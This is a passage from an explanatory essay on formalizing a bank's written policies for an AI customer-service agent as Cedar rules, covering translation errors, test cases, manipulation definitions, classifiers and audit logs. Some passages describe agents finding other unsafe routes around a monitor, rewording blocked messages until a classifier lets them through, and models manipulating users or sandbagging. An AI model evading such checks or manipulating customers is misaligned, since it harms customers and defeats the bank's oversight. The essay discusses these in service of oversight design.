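That last possibility is plausible. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's details and to obtain confirmation before a write. Agents that had never seen these rules might well have skipped both steps. But if a recorded run had no user who could confirm anything, the rules would block every write in it, including correct ones.

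Cedar also stopped many runs that only looked up information. With typed tools, it blocked 173 runs, of which 79 contained a write. The other 94 were among the 216 runs without a write, even though Mondl and colleagues describe such runs as impossible to block. The limit of 50 records per query is one rule that could stop such a run.

The block rate also reflects more than translation, because some of the rules aren't in the policy text. The researchers had another model copy those rules from the program code of Hong and colleagues' tools. The copied rules account for 917 of the 2,758 times a Cedar rule fired, about a third.

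A replay can also exaggerate the harm, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. A live agent might ask for the missing confirmation and try again, as FORGE's agents did when they lacked an approval. Live tests are the better measure if they count the tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule, which Dantas and colleagues call the safe success rate. They cite a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it suggests that a high block rate is poor evidence that an agent still works.

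### How often the translations are right

Neither AWS's post nor Mondl and colleagues' paper gives the share of sentences their systems translated correctly. The clearest figure is still the one for planning problems, which is weak evidence about access rules such as R1.

Dantas and colleagues note that language models tend to produce translations that are valid in form but wrong in meaning, which gives false assurance. Compiler error messages make this problem worse because they lead to fixes for mistakes in form but not in meaning, so the bank's reviewers see only rules that look professional.

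Even a translator that got 95 per cent of rules right would get two wrong, on average, in a document with 40 rules. Nothing would mark the wrong ones, so the whole translation would still need checking.

Measuring accuracy also requires an agreed correct answer. The Australian coders' rules had almost nothing in common as written, though many of the differences were harmless. Comparing a model's output word for word with one expert's version would therefore underrate the model. A fair test compares verdicts on the same requests. Where experts disagree about a verdict, there is no correct answer until the document's owner clarifies the sentence.

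### Checking a rule against its author's intention

The simplest check is to read each rule beside the sentence it came from. This is a good way to find a wrong number, a missing condition or a `permit` that should be a `forbid`, but the reader must understand both the policy and the rule language. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on formal models of the EU's data protection law, observe that legal experts need to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. The bank could have a compliance officer and a developer read the rules together.

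Even two careful readers would probably accept the refund limit, because "attempt" in the sentence and `request` in the rule look equivalent. The documentation of the event record shows the difference, but neither reader has it in front of them. Reading rule by rule also misses problems that don't come from any single sentence, such as a missing `permit` for `verify_identity` or a new `permit` that gets around the limits in R1.

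Test cases avoid the notation altogether. The compliance team describes some requests and agrees on the verdicts, preferably before anybody has written a rule. For the rules on refunds, during business hours, the list could include:

| Request | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|
| $500, no approval | Allow |
| $501, no approval | Deny |
| $800, same charge approved 29 minutes earlier | Allow |
| $800, same charge approved 31 minutes earlier | Deny |
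| $800, a different charge approved 5 minutes earlier | Deny |
| $40, fourth attempt on the account within an hour, after one denial and two refunds | Deny |

Cases close to a boundary are the most informative. If two compliance officers disagree about one, they have found an ambiguity in the document before it reached any code. The last case would expose the error in the refund limit, because the engine would allow the refund. But a team that hasn't noticed the question probably won't think to include a denied attempt. Tests written by the model that translated the rules are weaker still, since the model can repeat its own misreading. The tests also have to use the same unit for amounts as the real software, or they can pass while the deployed rule enforces the wrong limit.

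Translating the policy a second time can reveal questions that nobody thought to ask. Two people, or two different models, independently translate the same sentences using the same schema, and the bank compares the verdicts. For R1, Cedar's analysis tool can find a request on which the versions differ, such as a refund of exactly $2,500, and the compliance team can decide that case without reading either version. The tool can't analyze R2, R3 and R4, so the bank would have to run the same sample histories through both versions, and this may miss a difference.

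In the speeding experiment, any one of the 52 programs might have looked reasonable, but comparing them made it obvious that the students had read the task differently. Comparison can fail, though, when two translators make the same mistake. Both might choose `request` for "attempt", because the name suggests it and AWS's published example uses it. Two runs of one model are even more likely to share a mistake.

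The last check runs a new rule on real traffic in AWS's log-only mode, which records the rule's decisions without enforcing them, so the rule gives no protection during the trial. Reviewers can then judge whether the prose document required each refusal, which Mondl and colleagues' replay did not do. This would quickly show the bank that a rule stops ordinary refunds. Some situations, such as a customer approaching the $50,000 cap, may never arise during the trial. Because the agent never sees a refusal in this mode, the trial also can't show whether it would ask for an approval, give up or look for another route.

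Rules that are too loose are much harder to find in trial logs than rules that are too strict. A reviewer will look at a wrongly refused refund because it is logged as a refusal. The small refund at 14:15 would be logged among thousands of permitted calls, so the bank would find it only by also checking a sample of those calls against the document.

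## Why "might manipulate" does not fit a typed grammar

R6 is the only one of the bank's rules without a translation. A developer could try to write it in Cedar in four obvious ways: declare a yes-or-no field called `manipulates`, ban a list of techniques, measure how far a message changes the customer's choice, or ask what the agent was trying to achieve. All four can produce rules that type-check, but they give wrong results on ordinary bank messages. The four attempts leave out the word "might" at first because it causes a separate problem.

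### A yes-or-no field

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when { context.manipulates };
```

If the schema declares `manipulates` as a `Bool`, the validator accepts this rule. Cedar's analysis tool can prove that the policy never allows a message for which the field is true. The proof would still hold if the field were called `purple`, because the solver treats the field as an unknown value and does not use its name.

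Suppose two developers each write a program that fills in the field. For the message "Most customers in your position choose the premium account", one program returns true and the other returns false. The engine blocks the message with the first program and sends it with the second, yet both programs satisfy the rule, the schema and the proof. If the agent had only 1,000 possible messages, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign true or false to them, and the type system would accept every one, including the one that assigns false to every message.

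The field `linkedFrozen` also hides program code from the analysis, but a tester can check that code against the facts, since each linked account is either frozen or not. Developers can test `manipulates` only against their own understanding of the word. They could add constraints, for instance that a message nobody reads manipulates nobody. Such constraints would rule out some ways of filling in the field, but the developers would need a definition to rule out all but one.

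### A list of techniques

A list of banned techniques is a definition of a sort. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, use eight "manipulative cues". These are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. If other software labels each message with the cues it contains, the bank can write:

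```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when {
  context.cues.containsAny(
    ["guilt", "fear", "conformity", "false urgency"])
};
```

Now a customer is about to send money to a fraudster, and the agent writes: "The man who phoned you was not from this bank. If you transfer the money, you will probably lose it." The warning appeals to fear, so the engine blocks it, although the bank would want the agent to send it. An exception for true statements would allow the warning, but it would also allow the message about the premium account, which is true too.

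The list also misses some misleading messages. "The premium account costs $15 a month. Shall I set it up?" contains none of the eight cues, but it misleads a customer for whom a free account would be enough, because it doesn't mention that option. The author could add "omission" to the list, but every message omits something, so the author would then have to specify which omissions matter.

Researchers' lists of manipulative tactics differ. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) scores models on 15 strategies, including flattery and encouraging dependence, which the DeepMind list lacks. Two of the 15, flatly denying a fact and doubling down, never appeared in 13,000 simulated conversations. Yue and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training penalizes such blatant tactics, and that models have shifted to subtler ones such as obfuscation. If so, a list becomes less useful once developers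 train models to avoid the tactics on it.

### A change in the customer's choice

The author could ignore how a message works and measure what it does. On this test, a message is manipulative if it changes the probability of some choice by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a baseline:

|P(choice | message) − P(choice | baseline)| > 0.10

Suppose the bank sends the message about the premium account to 1,000 randomly chosen customers, and 300 of them open one. Of another 1,000 who don't receive the message, 180 open one. The difference is 12 percentage points, so the message fails the test.

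The trial doesn't show whose choices changed. The message may have won over 12% of customers and left the rest unaffected, or it may have won over 30% and put off 18% who would otherwise have opened the account. Both fit the figures, because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the message. But the engine has to decide about one message to one customer before the agent sends it.

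The result also depends on the baseline. If 25% of customers open the account after reading a balanced comparison, the same message causes a shift of only 5 points and passes. The DeepMind study had a similar difficulty. It recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with a model that had a hidden instruction to steer them. A control group read cards arguing for one side. The cards on supplements were unusually persuasive, and people who read them were more likely to strengthen their initial view than people who talked to a model without explicit instructions to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines may explain part of the difference between topics.

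Even with a perfect baseline, the test classifies good advice as manipulation. If 60% of recipients switch after reading "You have not used any premium feature this year. The free account would save you $180," compared with 5% otherwise, the shift is 55 points. A false threat passes easily if only 2% of customers believe it, although sending it to 500,000 customers would frighten 10,000 of them.

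The DeepMind results also suggest that the size of an effect is poor evidence of how it came about. In the policy conversations, models told to use manipulative cues did so in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for models given only a hidden goal. Yet the two groups of participants showed no significant difference in changed beliefs or actions. On some finance and health measures, the explicit instructions increased the effect. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change and maligning others with more, though the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

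### The agent's aims

A fraudster and an adviser can change a customer's mind equally often, so perhaps the difference lies in what they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. It also describes a rough test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intended an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better.

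The bank's agent can send the message about the premium account or a balanced comparison. Suppose each new premium account earns the bank $60:

| Message | Expected fees | Expected satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| "Most customers in your position..." | 30% × $60 = $18 | 7 |
| balanced comparison | 25% × $60 = $15 | 8 |

If the agent's goal is fees, it sent the first message intentionally. If its goal is satisfaction, the comparison would have served that goal better, so the first message was a mistake. The verdict depends on the agent's goal, which the engine cannot read. Carroll and colleagues note that language models often have no explicit goals or world model that an outsider could inspect. The judges in *CogManip* read the reasoning that a model writes before each reply, but that reasoning may not reflect what led to the reply.

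A definition of intent by Ashton, which Carroll and colleagues also describe, requires that the system be able to observe whether the intended result occurs. If customers decide after the call ends, the agent never finds out what they chose, so under this definition it cannot have intended the sale, however carefully it picked its words.

It is also unclear whose intentions count. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring them from the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. At the bank, the developers may have wanted a helpful agent while the sales department set it a target. Relying on foreseeable effects brings back the causal test and its problems.

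Even if the engine could determine the agent's aims, the fraud warning would still be an intentional attempt to change a customer's mind. To allow it, the rule would have to forbid only the intention to *manipulate*, a word the author still has not defined.

### What "might" adds

If "might" means bare possibility, R6 forbids any message that could manipulate some customer in some circumstances, which is nearly every message. For example, "Your card payment is due on Friday" could push somebody who panics about debt into an expensive loan.

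A rule could replace "might" with a probability threshold, such as more than 1%, but it would also have to specify the population. For example, a message about life insurance could manipulate 2% of recently bereaved customers and 0.05% of everyone else. If 5% of customers are recently bereaved, the average is about 0.15%, so the message passes if the rule covers customers in general but fails if it covers only the bereaved.

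It also needs a unit. Take a message with a 0.1% chance of manipulating any one customer, and assume that each case is independent:

| What the 1% limit applies to | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| one such message to one customer | 0.1% | Allow |
| 50 such messages to one customer in a year | 4.9% | Deny |
| one message to 1,000 customers, at least one of whom is manipulated | 63% | Deny |

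R6 fits all three readings. This part of the problem is ordinary ambiguity, and the compliance team can settle it by choosing one.

The estimate must also be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the cases given a 1% chance of manipulation turn out to involve it. To check this, reviewers have to count the customers who were manipulated, which requires knowing what manipulation is. Small probabilities make the counting harder. If reviewers find no manipulation in 3,000 cases, the bank can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But if they wrongly flag 2% of harmless cases, they would report about 60 false cases in those 3,000, while a rate of 0.1% would produce about three real ones.

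"Might" can also mean "for all the agent knows". An agent that knows little about its customers can rarely rule out manipulating them, so under this reading the rule restricts the least informed agent most.

### Heaps of reminders

Vague words are hard to define because of the sorites paradox, which philosophers have discussed since antiquity. One reminder a month about a loan offer puts no improper pressure on a customer, but sixty do. Yet a single extra reminder never seems to make the difference. If n reminders are acceptable, so are n + 1, and after 59 such steps sixty reminders are acceptable too. The paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap, because the original version asks how many grains make one.

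Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it lies, which would mean that R6 has a correct formula no rule writer could identify. Kit Fine considers every reasonable place to draw the line. If reasonable limits range from four to 20 reminders, then four reminders are acceptable under every limit and 21 are excessive under every limit, but ten has no settled answer, and a policy engine still has to return Allow or Deny. Others say that truth comes in degrees, so ten reminders might be manipulative to degree 0.4. The rule writer then has to pick the degree at which the engine refuses, which is another sharp boundary.

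The bank can choose a limit of eight reminders. Laws often do this, for example by setting a voting age instead of testing each person's maturity, and it makes the rule predictable. But the limit is a new rule. It permits eight reminders in one evening, which someone could call manipulative without misunderstanding R6, and it refuses a daily reminder to a customer who asked for one. An agent that earns the bank money from loans also has a reason to send exactly eight.

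### Vehicles in the park

Settling every borderline case known today would still leave unforeseen cases undecided. In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Nobody had thought "cat" a vague word, but its meaning doesn't settle whether this creature is one. Waismann called this "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness, arguing that more exact rules can remove vagueness but no set of rules covers every case that could arise. The bank's compliance team might rule on every message from last year and then discover that the agent has begun to imitate the writing style of a customer's closest friend, which none of those rulings cover.

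H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor would ban electric wheelchairs and admit horse-drawn carriages. Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose, since veterans might want to put a working army truck in the park as a memorial.

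Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives open texture as one reason some digital tasks will resist reliable automation however good the models become. One example is deciding whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant. This goes further than Hart's point, which is that the wording of a rule doesn't settle every case, so whoever applies it has to use judgement. Whether a language model can exercise that judgement well is a separate, empirical question.

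### Four definitions, one message

Scholars and legislators have proposed more careful definitions than the four attempts above. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions rather than a single definition: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Ward and colleagues, 2023) defines only deception, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. Under its definition, one agent deceives another by intentionally causing it to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. The definition is stated in causal games, which are diagrams that show how each agent's decisions affect the others'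 beliefs and payoffs. Belief and intention are then defined by how an agent would act if its information or the outcome were different.

The fourth comes from Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the person also makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

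The table applies these definitions to "Most customers in your position choose the premium account", assuming that the statement is true and a free account would serve the customer just as well.

| Definition | Manipulative? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | unclear | whether the agent meant to exploit the wish to conform, and whether the customer noticed |
| Carroll and colleagues | strong on incentive, unclear on the rest | how much weight each dimension gets |
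| Ward and colleagues | possibly deceptive | whether the agent meant the customer to conclude, wrongly, that the account suits them best |
| Article 5(1)(a) | probably not prohibited | $180 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm |

The definitions differ partly because the people who wrote them disagree about what manipulation requires. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since the target can often see what is going on. Carroll and colleagues also mention a view on which someone can manipulate without intending to, if they are reckless about the means they use.

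Article 5 combines a ban on techniques, a causal comparison and a test of aims, though a harmful effect is enough without the aim. It also replaces one vague word with several, including "materially", "appreciably" and "significant". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain the terms with examples and distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, but they are not binding and leave much to case-by-case assessment. A regulator can work with this because it can examine how a whole system has behaved and hear both sides, but a policy engine would have to apply the same words to a single message within milliseconds.

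### How far people agree

People sometimes agree on which cases fit a term they can't define. Several research teams have tested whether this is true of manipulation, using measures on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *MentalManip* (2024) and *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) asked annotators whether a conversation contained manipulation. In *CLAIM* (2025), annotators identified the manipulation techniques used in courtroom dialogue. The DeepMind study compared experts with laypeople on messages chosen because they were hard to classify.

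| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | manipulation present or not, three annotators per dialogue | 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | manipulation present or not, five annotators per dialogue | 0.429 |
| *CLAIM* | which techniques appear | 0.41 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | hard cases, experts against laypeople | −0.046 |

If annotators call half the dialogues manipulative, two of them would agree on 50% by chance. A score of 0.596 then means that they agree on about 80%, and 0.429 means about 71%. Agreement in the last row is slightly worse than chance, but that figure comes from a small number of deliberately difficult messages. On clear examples, a language model's labels matched the experts' 94.8% of the time. This is roughly the pattern Hart described, in which people agree on plain cases and are unsure about the cases around them.

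The most recent figures come from *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to influence other agents. Its 247 annotators checked the labels an automatic scorer gave to 300 conversations. They rejected about a third of the labels for manipulation, social engineering and commitment, compared with about a fifth for the other five techniques. One source of dispute was that the scorer applied the manipulation label when an agent reframed an issue.

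Careless annotators could produce such figures for any question. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) offers a comparison, although its judges were three language models. They scored the same 200 simulated histories on two questions. Their agreement was 0.648 on how purposefully an agent pursued its goal, but only 0.204 on how susceptible it was to manipulation. Susceptibility to manipulation seems harder to score, even for judges who are otherwise consistent.

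Once the document's owner decides whether a denied refund attempt counts, the bank can apply that answer to every later attempt. Disagreement about R6 can recur, because a ruling on one borderline message does not decide the next one.

### Measuring manipulation in models

Researchers who compare models can stipulate a measure of manipulation without an agreed definition. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on six tasks, each with its own measure. In a bargaining game, a model counts as manipulating if it overstates the value of its goods by more than 10%. In a debate, it counts as manipulating if it moves the jurors' average belief at least 10 points towards a false claim. In a sales conversation, the measure is the share of five factual answers that are misleading or false, and in a game about a shared fund, it is the share of tokens a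 player keeps back.

These measures are exact and repeatable, but they rank the models differently. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models on each of the first five tasks and found an average correlation between rankings of 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. They conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Another possible explanation is that the tasks measure different things, since a player who keeps tokens without having promised any is selfish but hasn't manipulated anybody. With only six models, a rank correlation would also have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

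*CogManip* has a different weakness. GPT-4o both played the human users and judged the conversations, and Yue and colleagues concede that automated scores may miss subtle or novel tactics. One listed strategy, "strategic sandbagging", was associated with more resistance from the simulated users. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, it used less emotional blackmail but scored higher on obfuscation. They suggest the increase may reflect cautious wording, so the score cannot reliably distinguish careful answers from evasive ones.

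A bank could still use such tests to compare two versions of its agent under identical conditions, but the scores would not determine how the engine should handle a particular message.

### The case for precise specifications

Some researchers still think that formal definitions of harm are worth pursuing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

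A vague word in ordinary language can still be given a precise substitute. For harm, Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. A program can calculate the answer from a causal model and a measure of how well off people are. This definition would also repair part of the causal test, because the advice to switch to the free account would no longer count against the agent. But whoever defines the measure has to make the difficult judgements, such as what the premium account's extra features are worth to a customer who likes them.

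A specification can also be stricter than the norm it protects. If every reasonable limit on reminders is at least four, a proof that the agent never sends more than four is useful even though nobody knows where improper pressure begins. This works well for quantities such as the number of reminders, but nobody has a comparable scale for choosing a safe margin in the wording of messages.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a record of people's choices doesn't show which ones were made under manipulation and which ones people would stand by on reflection. It proposes "thick models of value", which would also represent the reasons behind a choice and would restrict what can count as a value, much as a type system restricts code. Such a model would give `manipulates` more content than a yes or no. The paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical,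 with few implementations.

Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to a symbolic model, and that nobody can model people and their surroundings in enough detail to get strong guarantees against the most worrying threats. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency nevertheless committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas directed by Dalrymple. Its proposed applications include energy networks, where engineers can state limits in physical units. For instance, the frequency of Britain's electricity grid must normally stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

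A world model for R6 would have to predict how a sentence affects a particular customer. Such predictions might carry over poorly from one group to another. In the DeepMind study, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. A valid proof based on customers in one country could therefore be wrong about customers in another.

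## What to do with a standard that will not formalize

The bank's agent will keep sending messages even if nobody can define manipulation, so someone or something must decide how R6 applies to a particular message. A drafter can decide before the agent sends anything, a classifier at the moment of sending, a reviewer afterwards, or a language model each time it reads the rule's prose.

Legal theory also distinguishes rules from standards by timing. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard, such as "treat customers fairly", its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. The distinction does not depend on length or detail, so a hundred-page code on sales messages would still be a rule.

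### Replacing the standard with a rule

According to Kaplow, rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose (the figures are invented) that drafting and testing a rule costs the bank $40,000, that checking a message against it costs almost nothing, and that judging a message under R6 costs $2 in reviewer time. The rule pays for itself after 20,000 messages. A call centre that sends 100,000 messages a month would reach that number within a week, but a private-banking team that writes 500 letters a year would need 40 years.

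One message that escaped the list of manipulative cues was "The premium account costs $15 a month. Shall I set it up?", which leaves out the free account. The bank could require every message about the premium account to state the price and mention the free one:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when { context.input.text like "*premium account*" }
unless {
  context.input.text like "*$15 a month*" &&
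  context.input.text like "*free account*"
};
```

The operator `like` compares the text with a pattern in which `*` stands for any characters. The rule gives these verdicts, assuming that another rule permits messages in general:

| Message | Verdict | Does it fit the purpose of R6? |
|---|---|---|
| "The premium account costs $15 a month. Shall I set it up?" | Deny | yes |
| "Most customers in your position choose the premium account." | Deny | yes, if the bank prefers caution in borderline cases |
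| "Your premium account is now closed, as you asked." | Deny | no, the message is harmless |
| "The premium account costs $15 a month. Only parents who don't care about their children keep the free account." | Allow | no, the message exploits guilt |
| "Your account will close tonight unless you take out a loan." (false) | Allow | no, the message is a false threat |

A rule is over-inclusive if it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. This rule is both. The bank can add an exception for closed accounts and a second rule that takes every deadline from the bank's own records. Each addition makes the rules fit their purpose better but takes more work to draft, and neither would stop the message about parents.

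A stricter design removes the free text. The agent chooses from, say, 60 message templates that the compliance team has approved, and Cedar checks that the template is on the list. People then judge each text once, before any customer sees it. The values the agent inserts into a template still need separate checks, and the agent can no longer answer a question that nobody anticipated. That limit hardly matters for payment reminders and confirmations, but the templates may be useless to a caller with an unusual problem.

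Over-inclusion shows up in the log as refusals, but, as in the log-only trials, somebody has to compare the allowed messages with R6 to find under-inclusion. The bank should therefore keep the original sentence in its compliance document even after the rule replaces it in the engine.

### A classifier inside the rule

A rule can also leave the difficult question to a classifier. The term that the classifier fills in is an oracle predicate, a part of a formal rule whose value comes from outside the logic. AWS's translation of R5 contains one. With the call to the detector shortened to a field (the name is invented), the rule is:

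```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"file_dispute", resource)
when { context.ssnConfidence.greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.2")) };
```

AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows that the detector returns an entry for each number it finds, with a confidence score and the number's position in the text. The rule uses the highest score. According to Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the gateway calls the detector and adds the score itself, so developers don't have to change the agent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) stresses that the check runs outside the agent's code and that the service logs every evaluation.

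AWS's other checks score a text from 0 to 1 for categories such as violence, hate and attempts to jailbreak a model, and the customer picks the threshold. The documented examples include no check for manipulation, so the bank would need a classifier of its own. Its rule could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when {
  context.manipulationScore.greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.7"))
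};
```

The logic here is as exact as in R1. Cedar's analysis can prove that no message with a score of 0.7 or more goes out. But the bank cares about manipulative messages, and it can only estimate what share of those score below 0.7, using a sample that people have labelled. The estimate holds only for messages like the ones in the sample, so it may fail if a new version of the agent writes in a different style, even though the proof still holds.

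Even a good classifier can produce discouraging numbers. As an invented example, suppose the agent sends 100,000 messages, of which 0.5% are manipulative. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not manipulative | 2,985 | 96,515 | 99,500 |
| Total | 3,435 | 96,565 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 3,435 flags are right, or about 13%. In general, if b is the share of manipulative messages (the base rate), c the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

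P(manipulative | flagged) = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The result is low mostly because the base rate, b, is low. If 5% of messages were manipulative, about 61% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. At a base rate of 0.5%, the bank would have to cut the false alarm rate from 3% to about 0.45% for half the flags to be correct.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The classifier blocks 2,985 harmless messages to stop 450 manipulative ones, or 6.6 for each. Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if a manipulative message does more than 6.6 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That could be true of a loan offer, but blocking a reply to a customer who is trying to stop a fraudulent payment may do more damage than the manipulation would have. The bank could therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of message. R5's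 low threshold of 0.2 makes sense on similar grounds, since a customer can easily reword a dispute, while storing a Social Security number is harder to undo.

The 50 missed messages are among the 96,565 that passed, or about one in 1,900. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the passed messages at random has roughly a 60% chance of finding none of the 50. Annotators also often disagree about manipulation, so a 90% catch rate means only that the classifier flagged 90% of the messages that the test's annotators labelled manipulative.

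Retries increase the chance that a blocked message gets through. An agent trying to complete a sale may reword the message and send it again. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Rewording until a version passes has the same effect as deceiving the classifier, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive it. The bank can limit the number of attempts with a temporal condition, or send every blocked message to a person.

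A missing score is dangerous too. If the classifier is down and the bank's software leaves out the score field, plain Cedar skips the prohibition and the message goes out, just as the refund did on the unrecorded call.

### Leaving the word to a person

R3 also contains an oracle predicate, though it is easy to miss. The engine checks whether `output.approved` is true. A supervisor sets that value, and may have weighed the customer's history, the merchant's reputation and the plausibility of the story. The formal rule specifies when the bank needs that judgement and how long it remains valid, but leaves the judgement itself to the supervisor.

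*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) applies the same division of labour to American health-privacy law. Its logic can express every clause of the HIPAA Privacy Rule that deals with the transmission of information. It represents the subjective concepts in some of these clauses as uninterpreted predicates, to which it assigns no meaning. An algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing only what it could not settle. When new information enters the log, the algorithm runs again on the residual policy.

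The bank could audit its messages this way. Suppose it adopts the following rule for every message m, which is narrower than R6 because it clears all answers to customers' questions:

sent(m) and offers_paid_product(m) ⇒ customer_asked(m) or not manipulative(m)

The first run might leave this:

| Message | What the log contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| payment reminder | the message offers no paid product | nothing |
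| price of the premium account | the customer asked for it | nothing |
| "Most customers in your position choose the premium account." | the customer did not ask | Is it manipulative? |
| loan offer | the transcript of the call is still missing | Did the customer ask? If not, is it manipulative? |

The transcript arrives the next day and shows that the customer had asked about loans, so the algorithm settles the loan offer without human judgment. A compliance officer rules on the message about the premium account and the ruling goes into the log, so that line disappears as well.

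Garg and colleagues prove that their algorithm is correct and always terminates. If the log records every relevant action, the algorithm also effectively enforces all safety properties and their counterparts, co-safety properties, which a finite record can permanently satisfy. The proofs cover only the algorithm's work, so they don't guarantee that a reviewer's rulings are correct or consistent.

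With this method, the bank gets a list of open questions and knows who answered each one, whereas a classifier hides the vague word behind a number. Allen did much the same on paper by drawing a box around an unanalysed phrase.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per message, reading all 100,000 takes about 3,333 hours, or a month's work for some 20 full-time reviewers. Reading only the 3,435 messages that the hypothetical classifier flags takes 115 hours, less than a month's work for one reviewer. A classifier too inaccurate to decide cases on its own is therefore still useful as a filter, as long as the bank can accept the 50 messages it misses.

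An audit also comes too late for the customer who has already read the message. The bank can then apologize, reverse a sale and correct the agent. If a message could cause harm that is hard to reverse, the bank should hold it until somebody approves it, as R3 does with refunds.

A tired reviewer may approve every flagged message without reading it, and this is hard to see in a log. In the example, 87% of flagged messages are harmless, so a reviewer who approves everything is right 87% of the time. The bank can detect this by slipping messages with agreed answers into the queue. A growing backlog is another warning sign, since it puts pressure on reviewers to stop reading.

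### Keeping the prose and controlling how models read it

The bank might instead leave R6 as it stands and let a language model apply it, either the agent itself or a second model that checks the agent's messages. AI developers already rely on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random from a list. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and those judgements become training data. OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar prose document.

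The argument for judgement over fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a broad standard may cope better than a rigid rule with an uncertain future. Edelman and colleagues list practical advantages of text: it is flexible, people without technical training can write it, and anyone can revise it when a problem appears. If the agent starts to imitate the writing style of a customer's closest friend, a rule about prices and free accounts does not cover the tactic, but a model that reads R6 might recognize it.

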